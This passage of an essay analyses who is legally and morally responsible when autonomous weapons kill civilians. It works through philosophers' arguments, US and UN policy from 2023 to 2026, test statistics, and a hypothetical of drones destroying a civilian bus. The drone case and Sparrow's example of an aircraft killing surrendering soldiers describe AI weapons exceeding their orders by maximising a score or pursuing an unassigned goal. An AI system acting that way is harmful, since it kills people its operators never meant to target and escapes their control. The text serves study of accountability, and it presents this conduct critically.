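Crootof would avoid the problem of personal guilt by making states strictly liable for what their autonomous weapons do. The families of the bus passengers would not have to prove what the commander knew, or find a programmer who knew more. They would still need a court or claims body with power over the state, which victims of war rarely have. States that had to pay would also have a financial reason to test their weapons more thoroughly, but an officer who skipped the tests might never have to answer for it.

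## Whether the commander is morally responsible

A court may acquit a commander who still deserves blame. Suppose he sent an optimizing weapon down a valley road without asking whether its objective counted civilian vehicles as targets, and it destroyed a bus. The International Criminal Court would probably acquit him of attacking civilians, but the passengers' families could still blame him for not asking.

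The families might want the commander to explain what he did and perhaps apologize, which philosophers call holding him answerable. Or they might blame him, which implies that he did something wrong. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation has to explain the decision to operate, but may have done nothing blameworthy. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons depends on whether people use "responsible" to mean answerable or blameworthy.

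### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so after correctly recognizing that they want to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that any war includes accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that would make this the typical case.

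If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the people who deploy it take on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better candidate because he sent the weapon into battle, but Sparrow thinks that if the weapon is truly autonomous, the commander would take the blame for decisions he did not control. Orders influence what such a weapon does without determining it. Sparrow concedes that the commander is responsible if the weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can fully predict it. Using it is then like firing long-range artillery, where shells sometimes land in the wrong place and the officer who ordered the fire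 is responsible.

People can't blame the machine either, because blame makes punishment appropriate, and punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that others can take seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

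The weapon on the valley road is probably not autonomous in Sparrow's sense. He contrasts an autonomous agent, which acts on its own ends, with one whose actions are determined by the ends of others. An optimizing weapon pursues a score that people wrote, so it is closer to the artillery. A weapon that has learned a goal nobody assigned is closer to Sparrow's autonomous agent. His objection about control is harder to dismiss, because the commander didn't choose the bus as a target.

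### Controlling the risk but not the strike

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied to this argument in 2019. He accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and asks what a commander controls. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order he can give such that:

- if he gives it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations; and
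- if he doesn't give it, the outcome occurs in none of them.

This is a demanding definition, because an order that merely makes an outcome more likely doesn't satisfy it.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it bombs the compound whenever he gives that order and never when he doesn't. He therefore controls the bombing, even though the weapon carries it out. This case shows that commanders sometimes control what autonomous weapons do.

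Next, he orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets. While out of contact, it finds a legitimate target and bombs it. In some similar situations it would have bombed a different target, or none, so the commander doesn't control this particular bombing. But he does control the risk, meaning the broader outcome in which the weapon is on patrol and may or may not bomb something. That outcome occurs if he gives the order and not otherwise.

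Many people would say the commander is responsible for the bombing itself and not just for the risk. Himmelreich points out that this can't be true if responsibility requires control and the commander didn't control the bombing. Some philosophers drop the control requirement. They hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent, because he chose to drink. Others define control more weakly. Himmelreich keeps both the requirement and his own definition, and denies that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

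He defends this with the example of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but he is obviously responsible. Himmelreich argues that he is responsible because he controlled whether one of them would die.

The killer wanted a death, however, whereas the commander may have wanted only lawful strikes. Himmelreich therefore adds a case about a mountain rescue. An injured climber will die without help, so the head of the rescue service orders rangers to attempt a rescue that everyone knows is dangerous. The attempt fails, and the climber and one of the rangers die. The order was meant to save a life, but the person who gave it still has to answer for taking the risk. The excess defense likewise fails as a reply to a demand for an explanation. A commander whose weapon bombs surrendering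 soldiers still has to answer for the risk he took, even if he told it to attack only legitimate targets.

Himmelreich treats a weapon that somehow comes to intend unlawful killing the same as one that mistakes its target, because the commander took a risk in sending either. He also thinks commanders will usually know enough to be responsible, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and armies test weapons to find out how often.

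### What Himmelreich leaves open

Himmelreich argues only that the commander is answerable. Whether he is also to blame depends on the evidence he had and on whether he took the risk negligently or recklessly. Control is only one condition for responsibility, and on Himmelreich's account it is easy to meet, because nearly anyone who launches a weapon controls whether it is deployed and might hit something. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in determining what the commander knew and what he should have found out.

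He also does not say how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk. In the example of the killer, somebody was certain to die, whereas the weapon on the valley road was very unlikely to hit a civilian vehicle on any one night. If every conceivable outcome counts, a commander is responsible even for freak accidents, and holding him responsible for those means little. A sensible limit would be to count only risks large enough that the commander ought to have weighed them before the launch. Over a long campaign on the valley road, the risk of hitting a civilian vehicle was clearly that large, and we can judge the commander morally on the whole campaign even if a court considers only one night's order.

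The definition also depends on which situations count as similar, a question Himmelreich sets aside. The answer matters a great deal for an optimizing weapon, which will hit the bus in the cutting every time the same circumstances recur, because that option scored highest. The commander controlled this very strike, without knowing it, if the similar situations all have a bus in the cutting, but he controlled only the risk if they include nights when the road is clear. His apparent lack of control is then partly a lack of knowledge, which he might have been able to remedy.

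### The chain of command and the soldier's share

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that Sparrow's problem disappears inside a military hierarchy, which distributes responsibility among decision-makers at different levels and constrains everyone's autonomy. On this view, if armies use autonomous weapons within that system, responsibility for what the weapons do belongs to their creators and to their civilian and military superiors.

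The families can question several people, from the programmer to the commander, but each may have acted reasonably on what they knew. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility can help here. A group can owe the families an explanation or compensation, but to blame any one member, the families still need to find something that person did wrong.

Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Responsibility for the decision is hard to dispute. But "everything that follows" includes what happens to the bus, and Himmelreich would hold the commander responsible only for the risk to it.

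Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* addresses a narrower version of Sparrow's worry. Even if generals and engineers bear some responsibility, a further share seems to belong to whoever makes the final decision to kill. When a machine makes that decision, nobody seems to bear the soldier's share. Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, no one else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and under a commander's direction.

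Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private whose unit went to Iraq in 2005. Green and other soldiers left their post and raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had waived his criminal record so that he could enlist. Before the murders, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and on a mental health screening form he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis".

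Green was fully to blame, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. Schieman argues that Green's superiors are to blame independently of him, because they would have been negligent in keeping him on duty even if he had never killed anyone. Schieman compares Green to a weapon that is very capable but insensitive to what matters morally, because a commander decides what to trust each of them with.

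The comparison supports blaming a commander who had warnings, as Green's superiors did, but not one whose weapon passed realistic tests. Schieman answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that command has always been a heavy burden, because commanders are uniquely able to ensure that the killing stays within the rules. That is a good reason to give commanders demanding duties, but it doesn't show that a commander who fulfilled them is to blame.

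### Whether a machine can receive authority

A mission-type order gives a lieutenant the authority to make decisions and a duty to make them well. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that nobody can legitimately give an automated process the authority to start using lethal force. In his view, that authority must stay with a human who has a duty to make a considered and informed decision, and who judges in every case whether the attack is morally and legally legitimate.

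If Asaro is right, a commander does wrong as soon as he launches a weapon that chooses its own targets, even if it then hits only lorries, because he should have decided on each target himself.

The principle also seems to condemn some older weapons. Schieman describes the US Navy's Captor, a mine from the late 1970s that lay underwater and launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. No human would have considered each submarine before the mine attacked it. But an officer who placed such mines far from civilian shipping during a war would have made a considered decision about what they were likely to sink. This suggests that what matters is how well the commander could judge the likely targets beforehand, not whether a human approved each one.

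Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues roughly that a commander who authorizes attacks on certain kinds of target within set limits has delegated the execution but kept the responsibility. Filler compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision happens. The Navy still removes her, because command can't be separated from responsibility.

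The bus strike is hard to fit into Filler's account because it was within the limits someone had programmed but outside those the commander would have set if he had thought of buses. Filler would probably fault the commander for defining his intent carelessly. That is often fair, but then he is to blame for carelessness, not simply for being in command.

Filler and Asaro agree that these weapons may help commanders avoid feeling responsible. Filler calls AI a potential "moral car wash", because layers of computation can make a killing seem technically authorized instead of personally chosen. The Future of Life Institute quotes Asaro saying that commanders feel less responsible for systems as the systems become less predictable. The dice experiments also support this, since the people who cheated the most were those who only set a goal for a machine. But feeling less responsible doesn't make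 a commander less responsible, and it may make him more so if it led him to be careless.

### Whether blame is divided or added

Suppose a commander gives a careless order and a lieutenant, carrying it out, knowingly destroys the bus. People often speak of sharing or shifting the blame, as if each death came with a fixed amount, so that the more the lieutenant is to blame, the less the commander is.

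Any compensation the lieutenant pays reduces what the commander can owe. If the families' losses come to $900,000 and the lieutenant pays $600,000, the commander owes at most $300,000. Dividing moral responsibility in the same way can also seem fairer to the commander, since the lieutenant made the worse decision.

Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that one person's responsibility isn't reduced merely because other people are responsible too. Suppose two commanders give the same careless order on the same evidence. One commander's lieutenant murders the passengers on a bus, while the other's attacks a bus after honestly mistaking it for a lorry. If blame were divided among those responsible, the first commander would be less to blame than the second, although both did the same thing.

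A lieutenant's crime can still count in the commander's favor if it was very hard to foresee or if the order contributed little to it. If the lieutenant destroyed the bus to kill a personal rival, he might well have done so under any order. But an unforeseeable accident that came between the order and the deaths would help the commander just as much, because what matters in both cases is what he knew and what his order caused.

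So the soldier's blame adds to the commander's instead of reducing it. Schieman's other example, General Curtis LeMay, supports this. LeMay commanded the bombers that burned Japanese cities in the Second World War, and Schieman notes that people hold him far more culpable than the bombardiers. Schieman wonders what difference robotic bombers would have made. LeMay would probably have been just as much to blame, because he was responsible for the campaign whether or not the crews were also at fault.

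A weapon can't be blamed. Filler writes that the burden on commanders intensifies as systems become more capable and complex. If this meant that the commander inherits the blame a soldier would have borne, it would again assume a fixed total of blame. A better reason to think his blame can grow is that an order that doesn't mention buses may be reasonable when a trained officer will carry it out, but careless when software will optimize it. The commander has also removed the person who might have refused. If he knew this, or should have, giving the same order to a weapon is worse than giving it to a lieutenant.

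Sparrow's supporters can reply that the lieutenant's case involved a deliberate killing as well as a careless order, whereas the weapon's case involves at most a careless order.

| The commander's conduct | A lieutenant knowingly destroys the bus | A weapon destroys the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Both are to blame | The commander is to blame, perhaps more than with a lieutenant |
| Careful | The lieutenant is to blame, and the commander must explain the order | The commander must explain the launch, and may not be to blame |

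The dispute is mainly about the careful commander whose weapon destroys the bus, assuming that nobody else was at fault either. Sparrow argues that a person who chose that plan would be a murderer, so someone should be to blame for the deaths, yet nobody is. The objection is that the lieutenant was to blame only because he did something wrong. If nobody did anything wrong, nobody is to blame, just as nobody would be if a rockfall had killed the passengers. This seems right about blame, but people built and launched the weapon, so someone can still be asked to explain the deaths, unlike after a rockfall.

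Himmelreich says that a responsibility gap exists when a machine does something for which no one is responsible, but a person who did the same thing would be. He also denies that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. Taken strictly, these two claims leave open the gap he set out to close. He could answer that we may still truthfully call the killer responsible for the victim's death, because the killer controlled the risk. The same would then hold for the commander and the bombing.

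An explanation may not be enough for the families. The commander can tell them why he launched the weapon and use its records to show that hitting the bus scored higher than the alternative. But the score only explains how the strike came about. Nobody had a reason for killing these passengers, and Sparrow might consider that the disrespect he objects to. However, the families of people killed by a stray shell get no better answer, and Sparrow accepts artillery. The objection then depends, like Heller's legal parity argument, on how often this happens with weapons launched by careful commanders, and a commander who keeps launching a weapon that has destroyed several buses no longer counts as careful.

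### Whether anyone will hold the commander to account

Another way to close the gap would be for someone to accept responsibility in advance. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) examines Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's "moral gambit", in which the people who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon knowingly accept moral responsibility even for effects that no one could predict. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow this only for non-lethal uses, so it wouldn't cover the bus. Agreeing to take the blame also doesn't make a careful commander careless, although he can promise to explain and apologize.

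Chomanski doubts that armies would enforce such a promise. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called the strike a tragic mistake, and its investigation found no violation of the law. The Defense Secretary left any reprimands or demotions to two senior commanders, then accepted their recommendation to punish nobody.

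Chomanski traces this leniency to incentives inside the military. Amnesty International reported in 2014 that American troops had little reason to report possible crimes, and that commanders had little reason to pursue investigations that might cast doubt on their own judgment. Commanders could also block prosecutions. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to prosecute murder and several other serious crimes, but reprimands still depend largely on commanders.

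This makes Himmelreich's conclusion less useful in practice, because being answerable means little to the families if the only people who can demand an answer have reasons not to. It doesn't show that the commander isn't responsible. In Kabul, people decided to strike, so a machine's choice of target didn't cause the problem there.

If armies did enforce accountability, Chomanski sees the opposite danger, that fear of blame could make commanders too cautious. In the early 1980s, a team at the US drug regulator was ready to approve a new insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team's leader later wrote that a supervisor agreed the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

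Commanders could face the same temptation. Suppose a weapon would kill two civilians on a mission in which soldiers would kill five. People may blame the commander for the two deaths if he uses the weapon, but if he sends the soldiers, nobody can identify the three people who would otherwise have lived. Filler argues that a commander who avoids a more discriminating weapon merely to keep his own hands clean isn't innocent either. To avoid both problems, an army would have to ask commanders to explain why they held a weapon back as well as why they launched it.

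## What the commander had to do, with one case worked through

After a soldier or a weapon destroys a civilian bus, investigators will ask the commander what he did before the mission, during it and after any earlier incident. His answers help establish what he knew, what he should have known and whether he is to blame.

Some of the commander's duties apply whether or not a weapon can count as a subordinate. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

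### Six precautions and their human counterparts

Buchan and Tsagourias list many measures for commanders who use autonomous weapons, adapted from those that ICC judges listed for human troops in Bemba's case. The six main precautions are below, in the order a commander would take them.

| Precaution | Counterpart with soldiers | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the weapon's known failures | Know the unit's record and training | A software update can change a weapon overnight |
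| State the limits a soldier would infer | Briefing | No officer has to explain that a bus is not a lorry |
| Restrict area and time | Boundaries and timings in the order | Nothing, since the two match closely |
| Keep a means to stop it | Supervision and recall by radio | A soldier can also decide to stop |
| Review the results | Debriefing and reports | Nobody can replay a soldier's night with one order changed |
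| Suspend use after a warning | Removal from duty, then discipline | Nobody can punish a weapon |

The commander needs training on the weapon and must understand it well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law and that he can step in if it doesn't. He doesn't have to read the code. Buchan and Tsagourias call it nearly impossible to test every aspect of the software, and they don't expect him to predict everything the weapon will do. The warning signs about a weapon resemble those about a platoon. It may have mistaken a civilian object for a military one during an exercise, or a journalist, a security company or a technical report may have described a defect.

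Unlike a platoon, a weapon may receive automatic updates. Buchan and Tsagourias would let a commander approve these in advance, but only if he excludes any that could weaken the weapon's compliance with the law. A captain who can't tell whether an update could do that should treat the updated weapon as untested, because its record comes from the old version.

On the valley road, stating the limits would have changed the outcome. The captain can't list everything the drones must not hit, because he would have to think of it all first, so it is safer to list what they may hit. An order to strike only army lorries protects the bus, the house above the cutting and anything else he has forgotten, provided the drones obey it and classify what they see correctly. But the order also rules out unexpected, lawful ways of blocking the road, such as bringing down an empty slope, so the captain is partly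 back to prescribing the method.

Restrictions on area and time limit a weapon much as boundaries limit a company. The captain could have kept the drones away from the cutting, the only place where a wreck would block the road. Hitting a bus would then not have advanced their objective.

Buchan and Tsagourias hold that the commander's duty to control the weapon continues after launch. If he expects jamming, he needs a limit that works without a radio link, such as a timer that sends the drones home. A lieutenant who is out of contact may still see passengers through his sights and hold his fire, but drones will hold fire only if someone has built that limit in.

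The review afterward has to cover what the weapon hit as well as how it scored. The bus strike scored higher than the alternative, so ranking missions by score would place it among the best. Soldiers may lie in a report to hide a crime, but a drone group's report can be accurate and still not show a wrongful strike if it counts only lorries stopped.

Most captains can't rewrite software, so once a flaw is discovered they would have to withdraw the weapon and press their superiors to have it corrected. The ICC's judges expected commanders of human troops to press their superiors in the same way, and also to postpone operations and move violent subordinates elsewhere. They expected commanders to protest against crimes too, but this has no effect on drones because it works, if at all, by shaming the troops.

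A few items on Buchan and Tsagourias's list don't suit every mission. For example, they want the weapon to give a warning before it attacks, but a warning on the valley road would let the lorries turn around.

### The Pentagon's directive

US policy divides these precautions between the commander and the people who build and approve the weapon. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. Anyone judging a strike in 2026 should check whether the department has amended it since.

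The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A captain could meet the standard by judging beforehand what his drones are likely to encounter, if he has enough information.

Most of the requirements apply before the captain receives the weapon. Testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. Operators need an interface they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense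 can waive the review if the need is urgent.

The directive's rule for the captain himself is much shorter. People who authorize, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive doesn't specify how low the risk of a wrong strike must be. The captain can reasonably rely on a completed review for the uses it covered, but if officials waived the review, he has one less reason to trust the weapon and more questions to ask.

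Breaching the directive is not in itself a war crime, but a US court-martial could consider dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers negligence. Dereliction is a far lesser offense than murder, and it fits a captain who skipped a check his duties required.

### What governments agreed at the UN in 2026

The newest international text covers nearly the same precautions but isn't binding. It is a report by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties. The report sets out elements that a future instrument might contain. The group's chair told a later United Nations meeting that the group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

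EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the report's definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and fatally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the article, the combination need not be fixed. In a network, one sensor may find the target tonight and another tomorrow. So a captain whose drones take targets from such a network can't rely on the drones having passed tests in isolation.

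An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows the precautions the experts had in mind. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should make sure that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. States should also provide realistic testing, training for commanders and operators, and a way to investigate incidents.

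The draft provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", so the drones can't be blamed. But it leaves criminal liability to "applicable international law", which already has gaps, so it doesn't guarantee that any person will be criminally liable.

States weakened the text as it moved toward adoption. In August, the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, objected in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft no longer limited these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon working from old information would attack it. The dropped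 restriction would also have put the bus in the cutting off limits.

The chair explained another change on the day before adoption, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair said it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so the revised draft asked only that they be able to understand it. A state could meet that wording by giving a captain a clear manual, even if the captain never reads it. Armenia welcomed the draft's continued references to human responsibility and a responsible human chain of command. Türkiye stated for the record, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control.

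In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had also stressed the role of humans in the use of force as a way to ensure responsibility. Such resolutions don't create criminal liability either.

The CCW's review conference in November could have started work on binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a report critical of the outcome, writes that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November, states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. A reference to prohibitions and restrictions had also disappeared. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding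 ban.

The captain's duties in December 2026 therefore still come from the existing law of war, his country's rules and his orders. A court might use the experts' report as evidence of what many governments consider reasonable care, but the defense could easily reply by citing statements like Türkiye's.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Say that testers run 300 missions on roads like the one in the valley, and the weapon never makes a wrong strike. The true rate of wrong strikes, p, need not be zero, because a rare failure can easily stay hidden in 300 trials. Statisticians therefore work out how high p could be before a clean result became surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5 percent:

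(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The tests give a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent per mission, though the real rate may be much lower. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates this bound.

If the chance of a wrong strike is 1 percent per mission, the chance of at least one in 40 missions is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. If the weapon then makes one wrong strike in 40 missions, the simplest estimate of the rate rises to 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrong strike in the next 40 missions is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64 percent.

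| Rate per mission | Where it comes from | Chance of at least one wrong strike in 40 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The highest rate that 300 clean trials leave open | about 33% |
| 2.5% | One wrong strike in 40 missions | about 64% |

To show with the same confidence that the chance over 40 missions is below 5 percent, testers would need more than 2,300 clean trials. They can run that many in a simulator, but hardly with real aircraft.

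These figures assume that missions are independent, but real failures tend to cluster. If the bus runs only during a harvest festival, the weapon may go months without a wrong strike and then make several in a week. The average number of wrong strikes could be the same, but the captain would be less likely to have any and would have more of them once they began.

The figures also depend on the trials resembling conditions in the field, and this assumption matters more. A weapon that destroys every bus it finds in a cutting will pass any number of trials in which no bus enters a cutting. Testers would learn more from fewer trials if every trial included a bus in a cutting.

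The strike helps to check this assumption. If the rate were really 2.5 percent and the trials had resembled the road, the chance of 300 clean trials would have been about 1 in 2,000. So either the rate is well below 2.5 percent and the captain was unlucky, or the trials left out something the road contained. The strike alone can't settle which, because it is compatible with any rate from less than 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. Investigators can find out by replaying the night in a simulator and seeing whether the weapon hits the bus again.

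### The first bus

A captain has to stop supply lorries on the valley road on 40 nights. On the last night, a civilian bus is in the cutting, and the force carrying out the order destroys it so that the wreck blocks the road. In one version the force is a platoon whose lieutenant knows that the bus is full of civilians, and in the other it is a group of drones that correctly classify the bus as civilian.

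The captain had no warning in either version. The lieutenant had a clean record and had trained in the law of war. The drones had passed 300 trials, and the captain had confined them to the road and to the hours before dawn. But he had not asked whether their objective excluded civilian vehicles. The trials had included civilian cars on open stretches, where a wreck would not block the road, but no vehicles in a cutting.

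The lieutenant exceeded the order, which gave him no authority to attack civilians, and he is guilty of a war crime. The captain isn't directly liable, because he ordered an attack on lorries and had no information that a crime was substantially likely, let alone virtually certain. His excess defense succeeds on both grounds, because the lieutenant chose to destroy the bus and the captain did not expect it.

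A commander cannot defeat a charge of command responsibility by showing that the subordinate exceeded the order. The captain is not liable on that charge because he had trained and briefed the platoon and had no reason to foresee the crime. By the next morning he knows of the crime and must punish or report it. Morally, the lieutenant is to blame, and the captain owes the families an explanation of his order.

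The drones exceeded the order too, since the law limited that order in the same way. The captain used the weapon himself, so the prosecution would have to show that he attacked civilians with it. The trials gave him some reason to think that it wouldn't hit a bus. He can't point to anyone else's choice, but he can say that he did not foresee the strike, which is enough to defeat direct liability.

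Command responsibility probably fails as well, because no human subordinate committed a crime. If a court accepted Buchan and Tsagourias's view that a weapon can be a subordinate, it would have to decide whether a reasonable captain would have asked about civilian vehicles. The clean trials count in his favor, but less so if the test report described them, because he could then have seen that none included a cutting. A US court-martial might find him derelict if asking was part of his duties.

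Morally, the captain is in a worse position with the drones than he was with the lieutenant. He relied on an understanding that the lieutenant had and the drones lacked, so he must explain the launch and is also to blame for the missing limit. If he had asked the engineers and they had wrongly assured him that the drones would never strike a civilian vehicle, he would still have to explain the launch but would deserve little or no blame.

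### The second bus

The captain learns about the bus the next morning. He changes nothing, gives the same order for another 40 nights, and a second bus is destroyed in the cutting.

In the human version, the captain has left the lieutenant in command of the platoon, without punishing him or reporting the crime. The second attack, like the first, is outside anything the captain could lawfully authorize. But the lieutenant may say that he took the captain's silence as approval. Repeating a mission-type order without comment after such an attack can change what both officers take the order to mean. If the captain meant his silence as approval, he can't call the second attack an excess.

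If he did not, direct liability is still possible under the ICTY's test. The captain can still argue that the lieutenant chose to commit the crime, but he can no longer claim to be surprised, because the same man had already committed the same crime on the same road under the same order. That evidence is more specific than the troops' bad record in Blaškić's case. It would not be enough at the ICC, since the lieutenant might well have held back the second time.

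Command responsibility is the obvious charge. The captain knew about the first crime, had the power to remove the lieutenant and did nothing. He can be convicted in either court for failing to prevent the second attack. Both men are morally to blame, each for his own part.

In the drone version, the captain's liability depends on what he knew about the flaw and the traffic. The 2.5 percent estimate averages nights with a bus in the cutting and nights without one. If he has seen the drones hit the bus in every replay and knows when it will next be there, he is virtually certain of the result when he launches. He is then guilty even at the ICC, as the person who carried out the attack. His excess defense fails because nobody else chose the target and he foresaw the strike.

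If he knows only that it happened once, the ICC would probably acquit him. A court that accepts recklessness for attacks on civilians, as the ICTY did in Galić, could convict him if it found he consciously took a serious and unjustified risk. Leaving the objective unchanged after the first bus is strong evidence that he did.

Under the usual view, command responsibility still doesn't apply unless the operator who launched the drones also had the mental element for a war crime. On Buchan and Tsagourias's view, it easily applies, because the captain knew of the flaw and neither had it corrected nor withdrew the drones. The choice between the two views matters most here, because under the usual view the ICC could acquit this captain but convict one who received the same warning about the lieutenant and also failed to act.

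Despite that difference, the captain with the drones is morally at least as much to blame as the captain with the lieutenant. The lieutenant might have stopped out of remorse or fear of a trial, but the drones would keep behaving the same way until someone changed them, so their captain had at least as much reason to act.

### Counting one mission or forty

Before the first bus was hit, the tests had not ruled out a risk of up to 1 percent per mission, or 33 percent over the campaign. Under the ICTY's standard, 1 percent is clearly not a substantial likelihood, while 33 percent might be. But the prosecution can't use the 33 percent to prove that the captain was aware of such a risk, because it is a worst case and the real figure could be close to zero. The worst case is the right figure for deciding on precautions but not for deciding guilt, so he isn't directly liable for the first strike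 on either count.

After the first strike on a bus, the number of missions can change the result. The risk on a given night is still low, at 2.5 percent, but over 40 nights the chance of at least one more wrong strike is 64 percent. A court could find a substantial likelihood, or recklessness, if it looked at the whole campaign but not if it looked at one launch. But 64 percent is far from virtual certainty. At 2.5 percent a night, the chance reaches 99 percent only after about 182 missions, and it is doubtful that the ICC would accept such a statistical certainty as intent to attack the passengers of a particular bus.

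Whether a court should count the risk of one night or of all 40 depends partly on what the captain decided. If he reconsidered the launch every evening, each launch was a separate decision, and that night's risk is the natural measure. If he signed one order for 40 nights, he accepted the risk of all 40 at once. A court should also count all 40 if he had already decided on the whole campaign but wrote 40 short orders, because splitting the order doesn't reduce the danger.

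Nobody can calculate the lieutenant's risk in this way. Unlike a machine with a fixed failure rate, he may have become bolder after getting away with the first attack. But the captain doesn't need a number to see that he should remove the lieutenant.

Moral blame can cover the whole campaign, because keeping the drones away from the cutting for 40 nights takes no more effort than keeping them away for one.

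The table gives the captain's position on the per-mission count. On the campaign count, direct liability for the second drone strike becomes more likely outside the ICC, and the other results stay the same.

| | Excess? | Direct liability | Excess defense | Command responsibility | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, first bus | Yes | No | Succeeds on attribution and foresight | No, if the captain punishes or reports the crime | The lieutenant is to blame, and the captain must explain the order |
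| Drones, first bus | Yes | No | Succeeds on foresight only | Probably not; arguable if a weapon can be a subordinate | The captain must explain the launch and is to blame for the missing limit |
| Lieutenant, second bus | Yes, unless the captain's silence meant approval | Possible under the ICTY's test; no at the ICC | Attribution remains, foresight fails | Yes | Both are to blame |
| Drones, second bus | Yes | Possible where recklessness is enough; at the ICC, only if he knew that the drones would hit a bus | Attribution fails, and foresight is weak or fails | No, unless the operator committed a crime; yes if a weapon can be a subordinate | The captain is to blame, at least as much as with the lieutenant |
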